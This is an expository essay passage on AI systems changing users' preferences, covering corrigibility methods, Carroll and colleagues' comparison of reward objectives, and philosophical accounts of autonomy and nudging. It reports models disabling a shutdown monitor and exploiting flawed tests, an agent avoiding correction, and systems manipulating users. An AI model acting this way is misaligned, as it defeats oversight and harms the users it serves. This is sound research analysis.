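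The result is also difficult to use because the person, too, must follow a prescribed algorithm, and learning may be slow. In the general version, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds.

Another approach is to leave the process riggable but try to remove the agent's reason to rig it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but the user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. But if the agent plans as if its current reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it is corrected and collects diamonds.

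Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, develops this idea into a method for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The agent can refuse an update at no cost, so it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent one. The new goal then scores each action by the value it would have had if the agent had refused all updates, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting them:

score of an action with updates accepted = value of the action with updates refused + δ.

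Accepting an update is therefore always slightly better than refusing it. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it doesn't try to provoke updates. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1.0% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, so the transformed goal reduced their resistance to correction without improving the goal they pursued. The models received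 the goal only as an instruction, and training might give different results.

The transformation would likewise remove the walking app's incentive to prevent its user from correcting its goal. But if its current goal is to increase the number of accepted walks, changing her tastes would still serve that goal, because she is part of the world it acts on. The app would also have no incentive to ask for a correction, since it scores every action as if no correction will take effect, so someone else would have to decide when to ask her. And if the app has already changed what she wants, her corrections will reflect that change, and the app will accept them.

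## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Even if the walking app knew exactly what its user wanted when she installed it, what she wants now and how each prompt would change her, someone would still have to decide whether it should serve her earlier preferences, when she accepted 40% of its suggestions, or her current ones, when she accepts 60%. Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolate this decision by assuming that the designer already knows how a person's preferences can change and how the system affects them. They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. Each can either reward influence that the person has good reason to object to or leave the system allowed to do almost nothing.

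### A reward function that can change

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a person who can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
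- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), the score that the person would give a step while in cognitive state θ.

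Temporal feedback enters through T, because the action a<sub>t</sub> affects the person's next cognitive state θ<sub>t+1</sub>, an effect that a contextual bandit leaves out. The subscript on R matters because someone in one cognitive state can have views about steps she would live through in another, as when a sober person tells a friend how to treat her once she is drunk. Two reward functions can therefore give the same step different scores, and the model doesn't specify which score to use. Treating her cognitive state as part of the world state wouldn't settle this, since a designer would still have to choose which cognitive state's scores to use.

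The baseline for influence here is an inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, under which the system does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>),

meaning that it makes some course of cognitive states more or less likely than it would have been without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so it applies even to a system that pursues some other aim and changes the person along the way.

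A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it yields the highest expected total of R<sub>θ</sub>. A state is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it. The decision problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. In an ambiguous problem, calling a policy the best means favoring the preferences the person would have in some reachable states over those they would have in others.

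### Three steps of conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 under his natural outlook and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Each score applies whichever outlook Bob has at the time, so by his natural preferences, the system should do nothing even after he has become a conspiracy theorist.

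The appendix gives a second example with the same mathematics, in which inaction is worth +10 to the person before the change and −100 after it. Those payoffs give the following results for three steps.

| Preferences used for scoring | Conspiracy theories at all three steps | Inaction at all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob had at the start | −300 | +30 |
| Those he has at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
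| Those he has at the end | +300 | +30 |

Bob never changes under inaction, so its total is the same in every row. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by natural Bob's preferences is never to show him the material, while the best by conspiracy-minded Bob's is always to show it.

If the system judges each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment, whether influencing him is optimal depends on how long the interaction lasts. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20, so the system would leave him alone. Over three or more steps, influence scores higher. One table in the paper lists influence as optimal at every horizon, but that is true only under his final preferences, by which even a single step earns +100 in retrospect.

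Most people would probably side with natural Bob, but the second example makes it harder to generalize from his case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would give more weight to the changed Diana's preferences, although there is also a case for leaving her alone when she is tired.

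If it is correct to side with natural Bob and energetic Diana, no general objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant and express it as rewards.

Which preferences to serve depends partly on how they changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies moral preferences that shift over time, makes this point about choosing a learning method. If people's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, it makes sense to give recent choices more weight. If their answers are merely unstable, a method robust to noise is more suitable. A designer who does not know which process produced the change could choose the wrong method.

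### Eight objectives

Most of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare add up a score for each step and differ only in whose preferences determine that score. Another objective, ParetoUD, combines "Pareto efficiency" with "unambiguous desirability".

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Why it appeals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the preferences held at that step | The person living through a moment seems the right judge of it | Rewards moving the person toward preferences that yield higher scores |
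| Final reward | The total for all steps by the preferences held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections, so it gives influence an even freer hand |
| Initial reward | The total for all steps by the preferences held at the start | Changing the person does not change the scoring | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person miserable in pursuit of them |
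| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves room for people to develop | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that keep preferences on their natural course | Excludes influence by construction | Excludes welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
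| Myopic reward | The current step's score by current preferences | The system cannot plan to profit from later preferences | Influence can pay off at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The total for all steps by one chosen set of preferences, such as those of a better-informed self | Works well if the designer chooses well | Someone has to choose, and pursuing those preferences can move the person away from them |
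| ParetoUD | No single score: the policy must be no worse than inaction by any reachable preferences, with no further improvement possible for one at no cost to the others | No version of the person loses out by their own standards | May permit only inaction |

Designers often adopt one of these objectives without meaning to. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks comes close to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A team that learns a user's reward function once and then trains a system on it comes close to optimizing initial reward. Training a language model on ratings of complete replies resembles optimizing final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges after reading the whole reply. If each reply counts as one step, it resembles optimizing myopic reward.

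These matches depend on strong simplifications. For example, the system must infer a rater's cognitive state from the available data. If it can't, the learned reward function is probably a mixture of many people's preferences at many moments, which then works like a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose.

### Preferences that yield higher scores

Real-time reward adds scores from different versions of the person as if they were on a common scale, although it may look like the most respectful objective because it always uses what the person wants now. Carroll and colleagues show how badly adding these scores can go, using the example of a person who would rather the system did nothing in either of two cognitive states. In the first state, inaction scores 5 and the influencing action scores 0. In the second, inaction scores 25 and the influencing action scores 20. Influence puts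 the person in the second state, and inaction returns them to the first.

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Because one version of the person gives higher scores to everything, the system influences the person against the wishes of both versions.

Reward learning doesn't guarantee that the numbers measure happiness on a fixed scale, so a defender of real-time reward can't rely on them alone to argue that the second state is better to be in and that the person would be happier there. The person also can't fix the problem by exaggerating. Natural Bob could lower his score for exposure until the system no longer gained from influencing him, but conspiracy-minded Bob could then raise his, and neither would have a reason to stop.

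Recent work on personalization uses an objective with a similar structure. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of a user's preferences and revises it as they drift. If the user's favourite drink changes, the agent is supposed to notice and bring the new one. It tries to minimize the total number of wrong actions,

L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>T</sub>,

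where L<sub>t</sub> is 0 if its action matches what the user wants at that moment and 1 if it doesn't.

This avoids part of the problem, because a correct action counts the same whatever the user prefers, so the agent gains nothing by turning her into someone who gives higher scores. But the agent would make fewer mistakes if she always wanted the same drink, and the formula does not distinguish preferences that drifted on their own from those the agent narrowed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns of this incentive to make people's preferences more predictable. Whether an agent would act on the incentive depends on whether its training lets it discover that it can affect the drift.

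### Holding a person to earlier preferences

Using only a person's initial preferences removes the system's reward for changing what the person wants. But it can also give the system a reason to prevent such change, an effect that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his natural outlook and wanted the material to stop, the system would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, because his new wishes do not affect its score. Learning his preferences again each month might not help, because as long as the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say each time that he wants to stay one.

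A hypothetical version of the cooking game *Overcooked* shows how a helper might prevent change. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets θ points of enjoyment from delivering an onion and 1 − θ from delivering a plate, where θ is a number from 0 to 1. Doing a job also makes the person like it more, so each onion the person delivers moves θ halfway toward 1, and each plate the person delivers halves it.

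A person who starts at θ = 0 enjoys only plates. Suppose she is about to drop an onion into a pot as she crosses the kitchen. That would raise θ to 0.5, and she might then want to spend more time on onions. A robot serving her initial preferences has a reason to block her path to the pot, even if the onion would help the team's score. A robot serving her real-time preferences has a reason to block the plates instead, until she gives in and learns to like onions, because each soup gives three points of enjoyment to someone who loves onions and only one to someone who loves plates.

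AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms is one of several recent works that argue against freezing preferences.

According to its model, a system that learns only from past preferences gives a person's future selves no weight, and faster updating may prevent some of the lock-in. Faster updating would help the person in the kitchen if the robot noticed her growing interest in onions, but not if it never let her touch one.

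A system that optimizes initial reward can also push a person away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate being one.

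The best policy under Derek's initial preferences is to encourage him to write throughout the interaction. As a poet, he would score each of those steps at −10, but the system would not count those scores. The system earns its reward from his being a poet and gains nothing from his hating it, so its influence on his preferences is a by-product. A system that plans as if a person's preferences will never change can therefore still change them.

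Natural shifts reward leads to the same policy. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept both his ambition and his other job, so his natural preferences still favour poetry. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him at every step except the last, presumably so that the final scoring uses the preferences of an ambitious Derek. Under real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the assistant leaves him alone.

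Carroll and colleagues judge that leaving Derek alone is the desirable outcome, but acknowledge that readers may disagree. One argument for helping him is that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so an assistant that declines because he would be unhappy overrules him on the point he cared about most.

### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers disagree about how far ahead a system should plan. Some recommend short horizons so that the system cannot gain by changing people, while others have found that longer horizons remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It allows time for the gains from influence to make up for any initial losses. It also makes the system take later harm into account.

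All three effects appear in one of their constructed examples. Leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, and the person changes only after the second. Continued influence then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7 and so on, until the points per step fall below zero. The system must choose one course at the start and keep to it.

| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving the person alone | Better course |
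|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10, with no change in the person yet | 1 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

A designer who tested this system only at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive for influence and could miss the incentive at horizons in between.

Clickbait is the paper's example of influence that brings an immediate reward. A misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news, but it leaves the reader disillusioned and less interested in later recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader gives news 5 points and clickbait 8. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, and she then gives news 3 points and clickbait 1.

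A system with a horizon of one shows her clickbait first and news from then on, which earns 8 + 9 × 3 = 35 points over ten articles. News throughout would earn 50. The best plan is nine news articles followed by one of clickbait, which earns 53 points because there are no later articles for her disappointment to affect. If the system looks at least two articles ahead and makes a new plan before each choice, it always picks news, because the last article in its plan is always still to come.

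Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could help a recommender discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction, though it is still an open empirical question whether real recommenders find such strategies.

A longer horizon also doesn't help if the system uses the wrong preferences. Ten pieces of clickbait total 80 points under the trusting reader's initial preferences, however disillusioned she becomes, but the scores she would give while reading them total 17. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because she would have remained trusting if the system had shown her only news.

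The general result about long horizons concerns real-time reward. It applies to a finite problem with no randomness and exactly two reward functions. The person starts with one of them and changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the long-run average score per step, using the preferences held at each moment. Suppose that for some policy and some positive margin ε,

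r̄(after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε.

Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. Making the change takes a limited number of steps, so the loss along the way is limited, while the gain afterward grows with every step and eventually exceeds that loss.

The theorem does not quite cover Bob's case, because inaction returns him to his natural outlook, but the arithmetic is similar. The first exposure scores 110 points less than inaction would have, and each later one scores 90 more than inaction would have scored with him in his natural state, so influence has the higher total by the third step. The theorem does not establish how long "sufficiently long" is in other problems. It also does not show that the change is bad, since it would apply equally to an app that permanently taught someone to love walking.

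A system that plans only one step ahead can also behave as if it had a longer horizon. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The system considered one recommendation at a time, but the predicted session length reflected everything the user and the system would do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will converge on the policy that long-horizon planning would have found. Real platforms meet these conditions only roughly. Even so, someone checking for an incentive to influence users should look at the period the metric covers as well as the number of steps the software plans.

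Chatbots trained on users' immediate reactions are a current parallel to clickbait. *Position* (2026) cites a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew into days of continuous conversation while the user's sleep and eating got worse.

Planning further ahead would reveal such harm only if the reward eventually reflected it. If the reward is the number of messages, days without sleep may score well however far ahead the system plans. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) notes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Even with good measurements, a designer would have to decide how much a person's comfort now should count against her well-being later, which the paper treats as an open dilemma.

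### Influence that every version of the person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow beneficial influence without having to decide which preferences are legitimate. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as high as inaction. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the expected total score of policy π by the preferences θ. The condition is

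EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ in Θ.

Inaction always passes this test, so the paper adds a second condition, Pareto efficiency. The system must not choose a passing policy if another passing policy would be better for some version of the person and no worse for the rest. Neither condition requires adding or comparing scores between versions, which avoids the main weakness of real-time reward.

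The proposal works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Whichever career Taylor takes up, Taylor will then prefer it to the other, but will still think that staying stuck would have been worst, as Taylor does now. ParetoUD therefore rules out doing nothing and allows the system to recommend either career, but it doesn't determine which one.

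For Bob, it allows only inaction. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at k of the three steps, natural Bob's total is

10(3 − k) − 100k = 30 − 110k.

This is at least 30, the total for inaction, only if k is zero. Most people would want that answer for Bob, but Diana's numbers are the same, so the trainer can never nudge her either. If the walking app's user objected even slightly to the early suggestions, the app could not send them, no matter how glad she would later be that it had.

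The test also becomes stricter as the system becomes more capable of changing people, because an objection from the user in any cognitive state that some policy could produce counts as a veto. This includes states that only manipulation would produce. If a system could make its user hate every useful suggestion, it would have to respect the objections the user would then have, even if it never made that change.

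The veto also protects whatever counts as inaction, and what counts as inaction for a recommender is partly arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example because they expect a site that ranks items by users' votes to show it. If the default were clickbait instead, the veto that kept clickbait out would block a switch to news, because the trusting reader would give ten pieces of clickbait 80 points and ten pieces of news 50.

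Kanwal and Tran conclude that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add some account of how to evaluate preference change. Their conclusion is fair for Bob and Diana but too sweeping for Taylor, whose possible selves agree on enough that the system can do something useful. Determining how often real users resemble Taylor would require empirical evidence beyond these examples.

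One way to loosen the test is to replace the veto with weights. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal

 to combine a person's past, present and expected future values, which that paper describes as a guide to rational choice when values change. The weights then decide the outcome. If a designer gave Bob's two possible selves fixed and equal weights, a step of conspiracy theories would score 0 and a step of inaction −45, so the system would influence him. Natural Bob would need about 65% of the weight to stop it. Someone would have to justify that figure, and the same figure would also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana.

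Kanwal and Tran would instead use meta-preferences, people's preferences about what to prefer, to constrain how a system may change them. This could distinguish cases with identical payoffs. Diana may not want a nudge while she is tired but may still wish to be someone who welcomes one, whereas natural Bob presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest reward functions that score the change from one set of preferences to another.

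A designer would then have to ask users about those changes as well as about walks or articles. Their answers about the changes may be no more stable than their other answers, since a system that can change what a person wants may also affect which changes she would accept. For example, conspiracy-minded Bob might say he is grateful to the system for opening his eyes.

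## When influence on preferences respects autonomy

Bob's gratitude for his new outlook would persuade few people that the system had treated him well. Alice's case is harder. In Carroll and colleagues' example, she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food because she has health problems. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

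Alice had a good reason for the first request, and she made it with this situation in mind. An instruction to refuse future requests is useful only if the assistant still follows it when she makes one.

Yet the Alice who asks for the burger is the one who will eat it, and she may know things she didn't know before. Her doctor may have relaxed the diet. It may be her birthday, and people who say "any" rarely have every exception in mind. She is also a competent adult, and it isn't obvious why last month's decision should take priority over today's.

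The assistant could instead try to do whatever Alice will later endorse, since by then she will know how the meal tasted and how she felt afterwards. But the assistant may affect what she endorses. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the designers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It ignores her first request and supports her routine unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

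The same order for fast food could therefore come from a passing craving, a doctor's advice or the assistant's influence. Philosophers disagree about what would make the desire behind the order Alice's own.

### Whose desire is it?

Autonomy means governing oneself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Most accounts require competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. Alice seems competent throughout, so the dispute is mainly about authenticity.

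Harry Frankfurt's account is based on meta-preferences, which he called second-order desires. Alice may want a burger and also want that desire to move her to act, or want it not to. A person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but later writers adopted his view as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In one of his examples, an unwilling addict takes a drug while wishing that the craving had no power over him. According to a course page from Pomona College, the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have.

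If Alice wants the burger but wishes she didn't crave it, she resembles the addict, and her first request represents her better. If she has decided that she was too strict and welcomes her appetite, her second request represents her better. The strength of each desire matters too. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

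The soothed Alice is a problem for Frankfurt's account because she has no unwelcome craving; she eats without guilt and approves of doing so. But manipulation can taint a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves, and if a third level of judgment is needed to validate the second, a fourth will be needed to validate the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means acknowledging the desire, people can identify with their addictions. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes many traits that are plainly a person's own but that she doesn't much like.

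Gerald Dworkin put more emphasis on how people come to accept their desires. He required their critical reflection to have "procedural independence", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains as freedom from obstructions such as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. His account doesn't limit what a person may value, so Alice can autonomously choose burgers or lettuce, provided she accepts her values on her own.

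This excludes the soothed Alice's new preference if the soothing was manipulation. If the assistant had truthfully told her that one burger a week would not affect her condition, she would have relaxed for a reason, and the assistant would have told her something else had the facts been different. In the story, the assistant soothes her because soothing scores well, and nothing in its objective would stop it if she were seriously ill. That is a good reason to call the soothing manipulation, but the account would have to be extended to include it. Defenders of procedural independence must spell out its conditions, and "unacceptable social conditioning" is particularly hard to define. Alice's first request might owe much to years of diet advertising, in which case both requests would be suspect.

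John Christman's test for autonomy considers how a desire developed. In the 1991 version, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and involve no self-deception. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) argues that having coherent desires isn't enough for autonomy, because manipulation and conditioning could have produced all of them.

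By 2009, his condition was that the person would not be alienated from the value or commitment if she reflected on it at length, in light of how it arose. Alienation here means feeling constrained by something in oneself and firmly wanting to reject it.

These two versions can give different results for the soothed Alice. The earlier one depends on whether she would have resisted while her new attitude was forming if she had seen what the assistant was doing, and presumably she would have. The later one depends on how she would feel now if she were shown the training objective and the messages it led to. She might be appalled, or she might shrug and say that she used to worry too much. If she shrugs, and nothing is distorting her reflection, the attitude is her own under the later version.

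Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds it unclear whether the later condition is about mild or deep alienation. If only deep alienation disqualifies a desire, the test is weak, since Alice could feel uneasy about her eating for years and still pass. If any unease disqualifies it, the test is as demanding as the wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante also points out that the reflection can be hypothetical, with an onlooker working out what the person would conclude. If the onlooker were the assistant that influenced the person's preferences, it would be assessing its own influence.

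### Wanting only what is available

Suppose instead that the assistant keeps to the first request and refuses every order for six months, and that Alice stops wanting fast food. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster gave a reason to examine such changes closely. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference, in Elster's sense, is one that adjusts to the available options through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with learning, in which people find out what they like through experience, and with character planning, in which they deliberately try to change their own desires.

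A preference that merely adapted to a missing option tends to reverse when the option returns, whereas one that came from learning does not reverse just because the options have changed. If the assistant lifted its ban and Alice went straight back to burgers, her contentment without them was probably an adaptation. If she still chose other food, she may have learned something about her own tastes. Her case also involves some character planning, because she asked for the ban.

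People with few options may become content because they stop wanting more. These adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. If the voice assistant's users had stopped caring about the questions it couldn't answer, their satisfaction would have risen because they wanted less, which wouldn't show that the assistant served them better.

But not every adaptation is a mistake. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes them from the fox's sour grapes. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming is not deceiving himself, and it would be wrong to tell him that he really wants to run. It also matters, though, whether someone else imposed the limit and could remove it. Nobody can restore the runner's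 knee on request, but an assistant that shows its user three restaurants could show her thirty, so her fondness for those three is weak evidence that three were enough.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Public policy has a simpler standard. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people without removing options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Because this standard is based on each person's own goals, a planner may correct how people pursue those goals but may not choose new ones for them.

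Whether people are better off by their own judgment is a good test of influence when their goals are clear. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route to a destination the user has chosen.

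Influence that helps someone with a self-control problem can also respect autonomy. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and can't bear the gruesome pictures the government puts on cigarette packets. He quits and is glad. In Sunstein's terms, the pictures strengthen Ted the planner against Ted the doer, and he welcomes them both before and after he quits. Alice's first request fits this pattern if the burger is a lapse of self-control.

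In an online survey of about 200 people, Sunstein asked whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. He began the question by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small", so fewer would probably have mentioned one unprompted. Still, many people seem to see themselves as Ted does.

The standard gives much less guidance when a nudge creates the preference. Sunstein's Mary likes whichever health plan her employer enrols her in by default, the cheap Bronze or the expensive Gold, and thinks she is better off with it. Gretchen knowingly eats and enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer rearranges the cafeteria, then eats and enjoys salad. Sunstein argues that the standard still restricts the employer, because a cafeteria that left Gretchen disliking her lunch would fail it. That restriction is modest for a system that is good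 at changing what people like, and Sunstein himself recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a related objection to Thaler and Sunstein. They measure choices against each person's preferences with the errors removed, but behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of alternatives to begin with.

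In 2019, L. A. Paul and Sunstein identified a deeper difficulty, which arises when a decision changes a person's values. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates it with someone who would rather not have children. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is now sincerely glad of the nudge. His approval tells us something about his present life, but it can't settle whether the government should have interfered, because the nudge made him someone who approves of it. The soothed Alice's satisfaction has the same problem, since the assistant might have produced an equally satisfied Alice with lower blood pressure by keeping to her first request. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer when people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that direct measures of welfare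 may help, though the two lives may be hard to compare.

People can also end up regretting whichever option they choose. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a woman named Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

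One difficulty is that the question is idealized. Pettigrew takes it to be about what the person would say after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational ways of thinking. People disagree about what is irrational. If Alice cares very little about how she will feel at seventy, a planner might remove that as a bias or respect it as an opinion. Pettigrew would nearly always judge irrationality by the standards of the person nudged. Franklin and colleagues add that preferring calm, informed reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge at more emotional moments.

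Someone may be glad of a choice and still resent the nudge that led to it, because she would rather make her own mistakes. Pettigrew would therefore ask whether she is glad that somebody nudged her, not just whether she is glad of the choice.

### Giving every self some weight

An obvious repair is to ask for the person's approval both before and after. This rules out nudging the man who doesn't want children, because he would object beforehand. But Pettigrew describes another case, Unhappy Parent, that passes this test and still looks wrong. A man slightly prefers parenthood now and, if he adopts, will still prefer it to being childless, so he would approve at both times. Yet adopting will make him value his life far less in general.

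Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a series of selves with a common interest. Whoever is deciding should score each option by averaging how all the selves in that future would rate it, using weights that the present self sets. A nudge is legitimate if these scores favour it both before and after the nudge. The table gives his illustrative values, where Happy Parent is the man who starts out preferring to have no children.

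| Who is judging | Happy Parent: child-free | Happy Parent: parent | Unhappy Parent: child-free | Unhappy Parent: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, before deciding | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| He, after adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| He, after not adopting | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter. In Happy Parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and staying child-free scores 12. In Unhappy Parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. The method therefore rules out nudging the man in Unhappy Parent to adopt, which would make him miserable.

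The method also makes the nudge in Happy Parent permissible, though Pettigrew had earlier given it as an example that seemed plainly illegitimate. With these numbers, the nudge would be ruled out only if the present self had about 97% of the weight. Someone who trusts the original intuition will take this as a reason to doubt the method.

The result depends heavily on how enthusiastic the future self is, which a system that can change people can influence. Suppose Alice rates a life of healthy eating at 10, both now and later, and currently rates a life of routine fast food at 2. If she gives her present and future selves equal weight, the assistant may lead her to fast food only if her future self would rate that life above 18. It would therefore pass the test if it left her delighted with fast food, but not if it left her only mildly pleased. Giving her present self three-quarters of the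 weight raises the threshold to 34, but an assistant that made her enthusiastic enough would still pass.

Pettigrew can partly answer this. On his view, a person need give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, and she may give little to one she doesn't recognize herself in. Alice could discount her soothed self for the second reason. But the considerations he lists for setting the weights don't include whether someone else created the future self for their own purposes.

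Pettigrew acknowledges that the weights are hard to discover. People rarely discuss them, so an outsider would have to infer a person's weights from what that person says about their future selves and from their past choices. Many people have never set any weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have set weights that favour it, and he concedes that such knowledge is hard to get.

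Like real-time reward, the method needs a common scale for the scores of different selves. The result can also depend on how much detail the description of an option includes. In one of the 2018 book's examples, adopting a girl named Sophie scores 2 against 1 for not adopting when the description leaves out her temperament, but 0 against 1 when it specifies whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. Pettigrew's answer is to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. To advise Alice on dinner, an assistant would then have to anticipate everything she might ever come to care about.

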